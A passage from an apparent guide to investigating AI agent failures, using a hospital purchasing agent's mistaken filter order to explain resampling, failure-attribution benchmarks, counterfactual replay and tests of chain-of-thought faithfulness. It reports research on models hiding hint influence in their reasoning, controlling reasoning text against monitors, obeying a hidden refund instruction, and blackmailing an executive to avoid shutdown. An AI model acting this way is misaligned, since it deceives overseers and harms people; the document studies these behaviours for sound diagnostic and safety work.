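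An investigator who tries 20 irrelevant changes should expect about one to pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance. They should therefore check any apparent pattern on pages they did not use to find it, such as another supplier's listing for gloves.

### When the test differs from deployment

These rates apply only to the conditions of the test. Resampling at temperature zero can give the wrong rate if the deployed agent used a higher temperature, because it rarely selects the less probable continuations that might have caused the anomaly. Running a fully repeatable system 3,000 times with one seed gives no more information than running it once, because every run is the same.

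The investigator may not be able to match the original settings. *M-GATE* (2026), a paper on a grammar and translation benchmark, notes that some reasoning models don't accept temperature zero. On Claude Haiku 5.5, setting a temperature can produce an error, according to Anthropic's notes. The original model may also become unavailable. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement from its own service for 30 November 2026. After that date, an investigator with a complete trace from that model could still replay the run, but couldn't resample it on Anthropic's service.

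Some hosted models also restrict changes to a recorded conversation. The software for these models sends back blocks of the model's earlier reasoning at each step. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects a request if someone has edited an earlier message but kept a reasoning block from a later turn. Claude Sonnet 5.5's blocks work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. If an outside investigator sends them from another account, the service removes them and the request still succeeds, so the investigator could unknowingly measure the failure rate of an agent that has lost its earlier reasoning.

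The agent's surroundings can also affect how often the behaviour recurs. A test copy of the supplier's website may respond faster than the real one or lack its occasional errors, and obviously fake products might affect the model's choices. Runs from a single hour share server conditions and a model version, so 200 of them may represent the agent's normal work less well than 200 runs spread over a month.

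The investigator can check these results against deployment records. Suppose the agent failed in 20 of 400 recorded runs with the original catalogue page, a rate of 5 per cent with an interval of about 3.3 to 7.6 per cent. The test found 0.9 to 2.5 per cent. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the investigator should look for a condition that the test left out.

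## Finding the step that changed the outcome

Resampling shows how often the purchasing agent goes wrong and under what conditions, but not which step of the recorded run led to the order for 4,000 filters. An investigator or a model can read the trace and judge where the error occurred. The investigator can also change a step, rerun the rest and see whether the order comes out right. Reading takes much less work, but it gives only an untested guess about the cause.

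### What counts as the decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), the paper that introduced the Who&When benchmark, calls an error decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. In the filter order, either the right pack size at step 14 or the comparison at step 31 would have saved the order, so the error at step 14 is decisive.

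Other definitions lead to other steps. Under TraceElephant's, the decisive step is the skipped check at step 31. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) defines it as the first action that makes the goal unreachable. The agent could still correct a wrong note, so under this definition the decisive step is the one that submits the order. An investigator who reports that "the error was at step 14" should therefore say which definition they used.

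A later step can also look wrong only because of an earlier error. Suppose the agent entered "40 packs" at step 52 because it had earlier noted that each pack held one filter. The quantity was correct given its notes, but someone reading backwards from the delivery might stop looking at that step. To check whether step 52 was at fault, the investigator can put the correct pack size into the context there. If the agent then enters a sensible quantity, step 52 only passed the error on.

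Shah gives a similar example, in which a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to obey at one step and does the damage at the next, when it calls the refund tool.

### How well models find the step by reading

In Who&When, experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in failed runs by multi-agent systems. In the original paper, models identified the right agent at best 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step at best 14.2 per cent of the time. Naming the agent is easier because a run has only a few agents, and a model can pick the wrong step but still name the right agent. Models were better at naming the agent when they saw the whole log at once, but better at finding the step when they read it in stages.

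Some of the early failures came from how researchers asked the question. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the rules the annotators had followed. On the benchmark's hand-crafted systems, these two changes raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 6 to 24 per cent.

Newer models do considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on part of Who&When. The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

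| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The percentages for long runs suggest a test set of only 28 runs, so one run would change a score by 3.6 points, and the differences between the best models are weak evidence that one is better than another. Still, on runs half as long as the purchasing agent's, none of these models found the right step more than about 40 per cent of the time.

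Zheng and colleagues suggest that models can locate errors better than their answers show. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise the faulty step. On the short runs, the probe for a small model, Qwen 7B, was right 48 per cent of the time. When asked directly, the model was right at most 14 per cent of the time. They conclude that the model has the information but fails to report it. But the probe learned from labelled failures, and such a classifier can score well by picking up superficial patterns in the labels.

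### Surface patterns in the benchmarks

*Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to Who&When, replayed the opening steps of successful runs exactly, planted an error at the next step and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, it kept only the runs in which the planted error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause, so nobody had to judge afterwards which step was responsible.

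The planted errors were easy to recognise from their wording. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs by an agent that plays text-based games. GPT-4.1 found the planted error in 58.8 per cent of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2 per cent and o3 in 56.3 per cent. A simple classifier found it in all 311 by looking at the words of one step at a time, without seeing the task or being able to compare steps. In the filter order, this would be like spotting the misread pack size without seeing the catalogue page.

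In these runs the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped right after the planted error. Xu and Gao trained small models on the benchmark's labels, which scored at least 99.7 per cent. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points. The general-purpose models lost at most 9 points, so they weren't relying much on where the reasoning stopped. An investigator should be more suspicious of a specialised tool with a near-perfect score than of a general model that scores 57 per cent.

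Planted errors may also be a poor guide to natural ones. On another benchmark that Xu and Gao audited, a word-based classifier found 66 per cent of the planted errors but 20 per cent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48 per cent of the planted errors and 55 per cent of the natural ones. Investigators of real anomalies deal with natural errors. *LongRCA Bench* collects 1,140 long failures that nobody planted.

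A model can score well at finding the faulty step without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif studied airline and retail agents that serve simulated customers. In three groups of failed runs, always naming the last step was right 67, 88 and 96 per cent of the time. Most of these agents had done nothing irreversible but had stopped early or handed the task to a human, and the benchmark's rules placed the error at the step where they gave up.

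Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures to find out how often a decisive step existed. They looked for an action after which the correct sequence of actions could no longer reach the goal, and found one in only 66 of the failures, or 11 per cent. In the others, labelling a step as decisive was a convention, and a model could lose marks for identifying an earlier mistake that a developer would want to fix. Elsewhere, the share ranged from none of one airline agent's failures to 87 per cent of the failures in a telecoms test. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the content.

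### Checking constraints step by step

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, give the model doing the reading something more specific to work with. Their system checks the run against a list of written constraints and passes any violations to the model as evidence. For the purchasing agent, it would work like this:

1. The system converts the logs into a standard format.
2. A language model writes general constraints from the tool definitions and any policy document. One might be that the agent must compare the order with past orders before it enters a delivery address.
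3. At each step, the model adds constraints based on the task and the run so far. After the catalogue page arrives, it might add that any pack size in the agent's notes must match the page.
4. Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which has to be true when it does. The pack-size constraint applies only to steps that record a pack size. Code checks simple assertions, such as whether two numbers match, and a language model checks the rest.
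5. The system logs every violation with its step number and the evidence. At step 14, the evidence would be a page listing packs of 100 and a note saying 1. At step 31, it would be the missing request to the order database.
6. A model acting as judge reads the run, the violations and a checklist covering nine types of failure. It selects the first step whose violation is enough to explain the outcome, and can ignore violations it considers irrelevant.

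In a real run, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. The system wrote a constraint that counted the options in the tool's response, and the total was not 11. A person can check evidence like this in seconds without trusting the judge.

Barke and colleagues tested the system, with GPT-5 as the default model, on 170 failed runs that people had labelled. For each group, the table compares the judge alone with the full system at its best setting.

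| Failed runs | Median steps | Judge alone | Best AgentRx setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incident response | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Sample from earlier benchmarks | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The paper's headline improvement of 75 per cent is a relative gain over an adapted version of the Who&When method. Over the same judge without the extra evidence, the gain is 2 to 13 percentage points. The constraints didn't help with cloud incidents, where the best setting used only the checklist. They helped most with retail tasks, which came with a written policy to check against. The cheaper version of the system, which writes its constraints only once, costs about 18 cents per run, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone.

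Real violations can still mislead the judge. In one of the web and file tasks, the coordinating agent planned the rest of its work as if it had downloaded a PDF, but it had not. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked a request. The system detected the block and the judge identified it as the cause of the failure, but the block was a consequence of the earlier mistake.

### Resampling one step

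None of these methods shows that the chosen step made a difference. Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, tests whether it did by running the agent again. The tool treats the run as a causal model, in which each variable depends on the ones before it. At step k, the agent's state sₖ is everything it can read. The language model draws an action aₖ from the probabilities π(aₖ | sₖ), a tool returns the result oₖ, and both become part of the next state. At the end, a scoring function Y rates the outcome, for example as 1 for a bad order and 0 for a good one.

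An intervention changes one of these variables and lets everything after it follow as usual. The tool can force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the earlier history or switch to another model. Its basic operation is to draw the action at step k again from the same model. The tool keeps the earlier steps as recorded, repeats this many times and estimates

P(bad order | do(resample step k))

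where "do" marks a change that the investigator makes, as opposed to a difference they happen to observe. The effect of the step is the gap between this probability and the recorded outcome.

The difficulty is that resampling one step also resamples every later step. Suppose 1.5 per cent of the purchasing agent's fresh runs end in a bad order. Once the wrong pack size is in its notes, the agent skips the comparison in 90 per cent of runs, and skipping it then always leads to a bad order.

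| Step drawn again | Bad orders | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5, opening the catalogue | 1.5% | −98.5 points |
| 14, noting the pack size | 1.5% | −98.5 points |
| 20, checking delivery times | 90% | −10 points |
| 31, skipping the comparison | 90% | −10 points |
| 40, entering the address | 100% | 0 |

Nothing went wrong at step 5, but it seems as important as step 14 because drawing it again gives the agent another chance to read the pack size correctly. Similarly, step 20 has an effect because drawing it again gives the agent another chance to make the comparison.

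Shah's solution is to select the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, the last point where another draw could still have prevented the bad order. Here that is step 31. This answer is useful, but it leaves out the much larger effect of the misreading at step 14. Both effects show up as jumps in the table. The rate of bad orders rises from 1.5 to 90 per cent once step 14 is fixed as recorded, and from 90 to 100 per cent once step 31 is fixed too.

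The rule also needs many runs. With 20 continuations per step and the kind of 95 per cent interval Shah uses for differences, an effect counts as clear only if at least four continuations end in a good order. Each step from 15 to 31 has about a 13 per cent chance of this, so the rule has a 78 per cent chance of selecting one of the irrelevant steps from 15 to 30. With 200 continuations per step, it would almost certainly select step 31.

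Redrawing a step can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the agent always misread this page, new draws at step 14 would all give a pack size of 1, and the step would appear to have no effect. The investigator would have to insert the correct note instead. Shah has tested the tool's attributions only on small artificial models with a known cause. The tool found the planted cause in those models, but real runs have many more steps and messier outcomes.

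### Correcting a suspected step

Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, combines reading the log with intervening in the run. A language model divides the log into attempts, starting a new one whenever the agents make a new plan. For each attempt, it generates a hypothesis about which step went wrong and why, then turns the hypothesis into an edit to the plan or to an instruction from the coordinating agent. The system restores the run to that point, applies the edit and lets the agents continue. A successful run supports the hypothesis, while a run that fails even though the agents followed the edit counts against it.

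DoVer turned 18 and 28 per cent of failures into successes on two sets of general assistant tasks, and 49 per cent on a set of maths problems. On the assistant tasks, it confirmed or refuted between 30 and 60 per cent of its suggestions. The rest remained undecided, sometimes because an agent could not carry out the corrected instruction.

A recovered run doesn't prove that the suggestion was right, because the agents might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this with a placebo. They restore the run to the moment before the chosen step, replace the action and let the original agent finish the task five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action. The score is the difference:

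causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

As a placebo, Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at randomly chosen steps and changed nothing, and 28 per cent of the continuations succeeded. An investigator might have expected almost none to succeed, because the pair had selected failures that kept recurring when the agent started afresh.

In one study, 13 current models tried to diagnose 62 failures in a simulated retailer's back office. The best, Grok 4.7, scored 51 points on causal repair, and the worst scored 32. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the differences between models was statistically significant. There were five failures that no model repaired.

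GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step, meaning the one chosen by the most models, in 87 per cent of the failures. This was more often than any other model, but it ranked eighth for repairing the run. Popularity was still somewhat informative, since corrections at the most popular step had an average effect of 48 points, compared with 31 points elsewhere.

A successful correction doesn't always identify the original error. If the investigator replaced the purchasing agent's last action with a correct order, the run would succeed, even though the wrong pack size came from an earlier step. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their score measures whether an intervention works, and that the step it changes may not be the earliest cause. To check, the investigator can correct only the earlier step and let the agent continue from there. If the agent then places the right order, the later step didn't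 need a separate correction.

### Claims about a run's history

Many explanations blame something in an agent's history, such as an early mistake, a misleading message or a bad summary. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) that reading a finished log can't support such a claim, because a reader can't tell whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the agent to a point partway through the run, change only the blamed part of its history, and let it continue. They would also accept a less demanding method if somebody had validated it against tests of this kind.

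They describe four types of change, each of which could test a different claim about the filter order.

| Change to the history | In the filter order | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the error | Replace the noted pack size of 1 with 100 | The wrong note led to the bad order |
| Change the apparent source | Present the same note as a message from the supplier | The agent trusted the note because it was its own |
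| Substitute neutral text of the same length | Replace an irrelevant discussion of delivery times | The content of the discussion mattered, not just its length |
| Insert an error | Put the wrong pack size into a run that went well | The wrong note is enough to cause a bad order |

Whether a model corrects a false claim can depend heavily on where the claim appears to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers presented identical false claims either as a model's own reasoning or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Changing the apparent source shifted correction rates by 23 to 93 percentage points.

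They also show how a count of failures can mislead. In a benchmark of attacks on agents, 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services, but 84.6 per cent of the tasks they classified delivered the attack that way, so the high share isn't evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to this channel. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they couldn't tell whether the channel made any difference.

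Editing only the history can create a situation that would never arise. Suppose the purchasing agent had already put 40 packs in its online basket by step 20. If the investigator corrects the note at step 21 but leaves the basket alone, the agent sees a pack size of 100 and a basket that contradicts it. The test then shows how the agent handles that contradiction. To learn what would have happened if the agent had read the page correctly, the investigator has to restart from before the basket changed or correct the basket as well.

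According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, several existing tools run such tests, including DoVer and Causal Agent Replay, but none comes with a measurement of how often its restored runs match the originals. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own experiment, the restored copies had the same kind of random-number problem that Liu and Lu found in AppWorld, and differed from the live run in up to 20 of 24 cases. But the final result was the same every time and the experiment didn't use a language model, so it isn't evidence that such mismatches have led anyone to the wrong cause.

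Their main argument is convincing for claims about causes, but investigators can establish that an error occurred without running anything. Anyone can read that the catalogue page listed 100 and the note listed 1. Investigators need the experiment to show that the order would have been right without the error. If the agent's tools had irreversible effects and there is no test copy of them, the experiment may be impossible, and the investigator should describe the cause as probable.

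### When two errors act together

The purchasing run contains errors at steps 14 and 31, and correcting them one at a time can give a misleading result. Suppose the investigator restarts the run many times, correcting neither error, one of them or both. When neither is corrected, 90 per cent of the restarts end in a bad order. When both are corrected, 10 per cent still do, for unrelated reasons.

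If the failure required both errors, the wrong pack size does no harm unless the agent also skips the comparison, so correcting either error reduces the failure rate from 90 to 10 per cent.

Either error could also have been enough by itself to cause the 40-pack order. Suppose the agent did look up a past order at step 31, but misread the pack size there as 1 too. Its instructions are to use whichever figure gives the larger order, so that the hospital never runs short. Either wrong figure would then lead to 40 packs, so correcting only one would change nothing.

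| Errors left in the run | Failure rate if both were needed | Failure rate if either was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 14 and 31 | 90% | 90% |
| Step 14 only | 10% | 90% |
| Step 31 only | 10% | 90% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |

An investigator who corrected one step at a time would go wrong in both cases. If both errors were needed, each correction would appear to remove 80 points of failure, or 160 in total, when there were only 80 to remove. If either error was enough, neither correction alone would have any effect, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that neither step mattered.

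Shah uses Shapley values to divide the responsibility. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a participant's average contribution over every order in which the participants could join. If v is the failure rate with the listed errors left in the run, the value for step 14 is

φ₁₄ = ½[(v(14) − v(none)) + (v(14, 31) − v(31))]

If both errors were needed, this is ½[(0.1 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.1)] = 0.4. If either was enough, it is ½[(0.9 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.9)] = 0.4. Step 31 also gets 0.4 in both cases. The values add up to the correct total of 0.8, but they don't distinguish between two cases that need different repairs. The hospital can fix whichever error is cheaper to fix if both were needed, but it has to fix both if either was enough.

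The four failure rates do distinguish the two cases, so the investigator should report them alongside any Shapley values. They can also be combined into a single measure of interaction:

v(14, 31) − v(14) − v(31) + v(none)

This is +0.8 when both errors are needed and −0.8 when either is enough. It would be zero if each error added its own amount to the failure rate regardless of the other.

Testing every combination of two suspected steps takes only four conditions, but ten steps would take 1,024. Shah's tool therefore estimates Shapley values from a random sample of orderings. In an artificial run where two steps had to fail together and a third was irrelevant, it gave the three steps values of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. The correct values for the first two were equal and summed to 0.91, so the estimate was close. The tool resamples the other steps instead of correcting them, so it will still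 miss an error that the agent repeats every time.

### When experts name different steps

Experts often disagree about the decisive step. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three specialists to mark every step that contributed to failure in each of 289 runs. The specialists worked independently and had no guidance on the correct strategy. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16 per cent were marked by all three, 28 per cent by two, and 56 per cent by just one.

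When experts disagree about which step changed the outcome, In and colleagues treat their answers as different valid perspectives. For example, one expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another would accept writing code. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, ranks steps by the number of experts who marked them and scores models on how well they reproduce the ranking. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 for long runs and 0.79 for short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random answers. Combining one answer from each of several models worked better than combining several answers from the same model.

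Ma and colleagues conclude that models seemed bad at finding errors only because earlier benchmarks accepted a single answer. Their results partly support this. When they reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases, they found the official answer uncertain in 14. GPT-5 matched the official answer in 7 per cent of the uncertain cases and 53 per cent of the clear ones. But GPT-5 still got nearly half of the clear cases wrong, so the benchmark's design can't be the whole explanation.

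Some of the disagreement may also be ordinary error. Nobody knows which of the marked steps would have changed the outcome, because In and colleagues didn't rerun anything. Agreement between annotators doesn't prove that a step changed the outcome either. Three annotators in Barke and colleagues' study agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, but they had worked with the same detailed definitions. An investigator can use the experts' ranking to decide which steps to test first.

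Testing sometimes shows that correcting any one of several steps can improve the outcome. In one of Canale and Soulis's runs, an agent failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, and the run then succeeded in four or five out of five attempts, compared with one out of five with the original action. Two other models made the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and the run then succeeded in three out of five attempts, compared with none with the original action. Both corrections helped, so neither step can be called the only cause.

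The investigator can report the failure rates before and after each correction, and say whether the corrections work separately or only together. If two agents were at fault, the report should name both. In one run that Ma and colleagues reviewed, a coordinating agent told a web-browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated without reporting the problem. If the agents made several separate attempts at the task, each attempt may need its own explanation.

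A range of steps may be more accurate than a single step when an error develops gradually. *Fine-MFA* (2026), a benchmark of 270 failures by agents that work with images, scores a predicted range by dividing the number of steps it shares with the correct range by the total number of steps the two ranges cover. If the correct range is steps 14 to 18 and a model answers 12 to 16, the ranges share three steps out of seven, for a score of 0.43.

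An omission may not belong to any particular step. If the purchasing agent's instructions had asked for a comparison with past orders at some point before submission, the agent could have made it at any step after 14. The investigator can test whether the omission mattered by inserting the comparison at several points and letting the run continue from each. If the bad order is prevented every time, the investigator can report that the agent never made the comparison and that making it at any time before submission would have prevented the bad order.

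## Testing the reasons an agent gives

If the maintenance manager asks the purchasing agent why it ordered 4,000 filters, the agent may answer that the supplier was offering a bulk discount. Its chain of thought just before the order might mention the discount too. This reason is sensible but doesn't fit the record, because the agent wrote in its notes that it was buying only 40. Accepting it would lead the hospital to a different repair, such as telling the agent to ignore discounts.

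An investigator can treat both the agent's chain of thought and its answer after the run as testimony. They may suggest a cause that nobody had thought to test, but they can't show that the cause was real. The chain of thought becomes part of the context, so it can affect the next action. The answer is a post-hoc explanation that came too late to affect the order.

### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

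A model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text. It has the transcript in its context, and its training data contained many examples of people explaining their purchases. It could therefore give the discount as the reason even if the discount had made no difference, just as a stranger reading the transcript could.

The transcript doesn't contain the model's internal calculations from step 14. The model repeats some of them when it rereads the transcript, so it may have information that a stranger lacks, but its answer may not reflect that information. For example, models asked how they added two numbers have described a method that doesn't match their internal arithmetic. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) extends this doubt to the chain of thought, which it describes as text produced after, alongside or only partly through the calculations behind the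 answer.

Good writing makes an agent's reasons harder to judge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took a fluent style as a sign of accuracy.

### Whether reasoning mentions a planted hint

Checking a stated reason is difficult because nobody knows the true one. Hint experiments address this by introducing a possible cause. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

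*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment of this kind by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which used six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

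These rates depend heavily on the test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without training in extended reasoning. In another experiment that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

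Young repeated the six-hint design on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The 41,832 runs work out at one per model, question and condition, so a few answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the hint. The scoring is also uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

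A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that short answers leave out most of the reasoning. The keyword search also counts mentions that deny any influence. Under either explanation, an investigator who has only the agent's final messages will miss many mentions of the hint.

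Models can produce unfaithful reasoning even without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. If a model answers yes to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and gives a coherent argument each time, at least one of those arguments can't be the real basis of a consistent judgement.

### Less to read in newer models

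*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways reasoning text can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes a justification | Plant a cue and see whether the reasoning acknowledges it |
| Writing gives the model room to calculate, but the words don't match the calculation | Alter or remove the reasoning and see whether performance falls |
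| The choice of words carries hidden information | Paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance falls |

Davies and Bearman found that, as of October 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported a full set of these tests.

The tests that developers report suggest that reasoning is becoming harder to use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model, the monitor, tries to answer questions about what Astra did, such as whether a planted change influenced Astra's answer. When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing.

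In two of the tests, the planted change shifted Astra's answers across many runs, but even when Astra wrote at length, each chain of thought still gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change. An investigator reading one of these chains of thought would see nothing wrong.

Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed an instruction about form or content 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. In one case it filled its reasoning with a description of a quiet, sunlit room, as instructed, and still answered a trivia question correctly. Davies and Bearman point out that a model with this ability may never use it to hide anything.

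Other developers report mixed results. Google DeepMind says its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible and informative. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its own tests, but less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Changing the evidence and running the agent again

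An investigator can test a stated reason by changing the evidence it depends on. For the discount, the test would go like this:

1. Turn the reason into a prediction. If the discount made the agent order 40 packs, it should do so less often without the discount.
2. Find every mention of the discount. Suppose it appears on the catalogue page and in the agent's reasoning from step 50 onwards.
3. Restore the run to a point before the agent first wrote about the discount. Step 15 will do, just after the agent noted the wrong pack size.
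4. Delete the discount from the page in the saved context and from the test copy of the supplier's website. Leave everything else alone.
5. Let the agent continue many times with the discount and many times without it, then compare how often it orders 40 packs.

The results might look like this, with a third condition that tests the rival explanation:

| Discount | Pack size in the notes | Orders for 40 packs |
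|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 180 of 200 |
| Removed | 1 | 178 of 200 |
| Present | 100 | 20 of 200 |

Removing the discount lowers the rate by one percentage point, with a 95 per cent interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 7. The discount may have had a small effect, but it can't explain most of these orders. Correcting the pack size lowers the rate by 80 points.

If removing the discount had made a large difference, the investigator would still need to check why. A discount also lowers the total price, and the agent might be responding to the lower total rather than to the discount itself. Removing the discount and cutting the list price by the same amount would show which one mattered.

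This test starts after the misreading, so it can't show whether the discount helped to cause it. To find out, the investigator would have to restart before step 14, where only 1.5 per cent of runs go wrong. They would need about 3,100 runs with the discount and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the discount had doubled the error rate from 0.75 to 1.5 per cent.

The restart point matters because reasoning can preserve the effect of evidence that has been removed. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) collected 40 chains of thought in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it. They attached the opening sentences of each to the same question without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.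 If the investigator deleted the discount but kept reasoning that it had shaped, the test would understate the discount's effect.

Macar and colleagues use the term "nudged reasoning" for cases where a hint biases many small choices in a model's reasoning, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when there was a hint. On their account, the model doesn't necessarily pick the answer first and then invent an argument for it, so there may be no single false sentence for an investigator to find.

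### What such tests have found

An AI agent can carry out these tests cheaply. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a model a prompt 30 times, looks for unexpected behaviour, then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how each edit changes how often the behaviour occurs. A complete investigation costs $1 to $2, but most of the prompts were ordinary conversations, and long agent runs would cost more. Anthropic used related methods in its investigation of the Claude Mythos 5 incident.

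In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. The two inputs were named "max" and "min", although they didn't work as a maximum and a minimum. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30, while removing all the surrounding code made almost no difference.

A user asked the model Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when Karvonen and colleagues moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

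Sometimes the reasoning leaves out the decision. When asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, the same model portrayed him as peace-seeking in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of its 30 chains of thought, it wrote nothing about how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, only three responses portrayed the leader as peace-seeking, which suggests that the model's knowledge of Wilson had overridden the request.

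Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured changes as established. The overall explanation of those changes may be incomplete, because an edit can change more than one thing and the investigating model may never try the edit that matters most.

### Measuring the influence of one sentence

Investigators can use the same approach on the reasoning text itself. Suppose s is everything in the context before a sentence a. The effect of the sentence is

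A(s, a) = P(same outcome | s, a) − P(same outcome | s)

where each probability comes from letting the model continue many times. This is the jump between neighbouring steps from the earlier resampling table, measured between sentences.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) measured how much individual sentences in a model's reasoning influenced its answer. It compared the answers from 100 continuations in which the model wrote a given sentence with those from 100 in which it wrote something with a different meaning. A few sentences had much more influence than the others, typically those where the model made a plan or went back on an earlier idea.

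A model may repeat an idea after someone removes it from the model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues therefore kept replacing sentences until the idea no longer came back, and counted how many replacements this took. In their fictional scenario, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In some runs the model blackmailed the executive, and its reasoning often contained sentences about its own survival. Those sentences disappeared after one to four replacements, and removing them barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect on that choice.

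An investigator who read one of these transcripts would probably have reported self-preservation as the motive. The experiment is evidence against that, although Macar and colleagues caution that something inside the model could still correspond to such a motive without depending on those sentences.

They also found that handwritten sentences are a poor way to test reasoning. Inserting one to discourage blackmail usually had little effect. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. To test the purchasing agent's reasoning, the investigator should therefore sample alternatives from the agent instead of writing them.

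Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show which sentences affect its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each step in small models' solutions to maths problems, using 50 continuations per step. In one solution, the model twice wondered, in very similar words, whether it had made an error. One remark had no effect, while the other raised the chance of the answer the model eventually gave from about 52 to 94 per cent. In the main test set, only 1.8 per cent of steps clearly shifted the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points.

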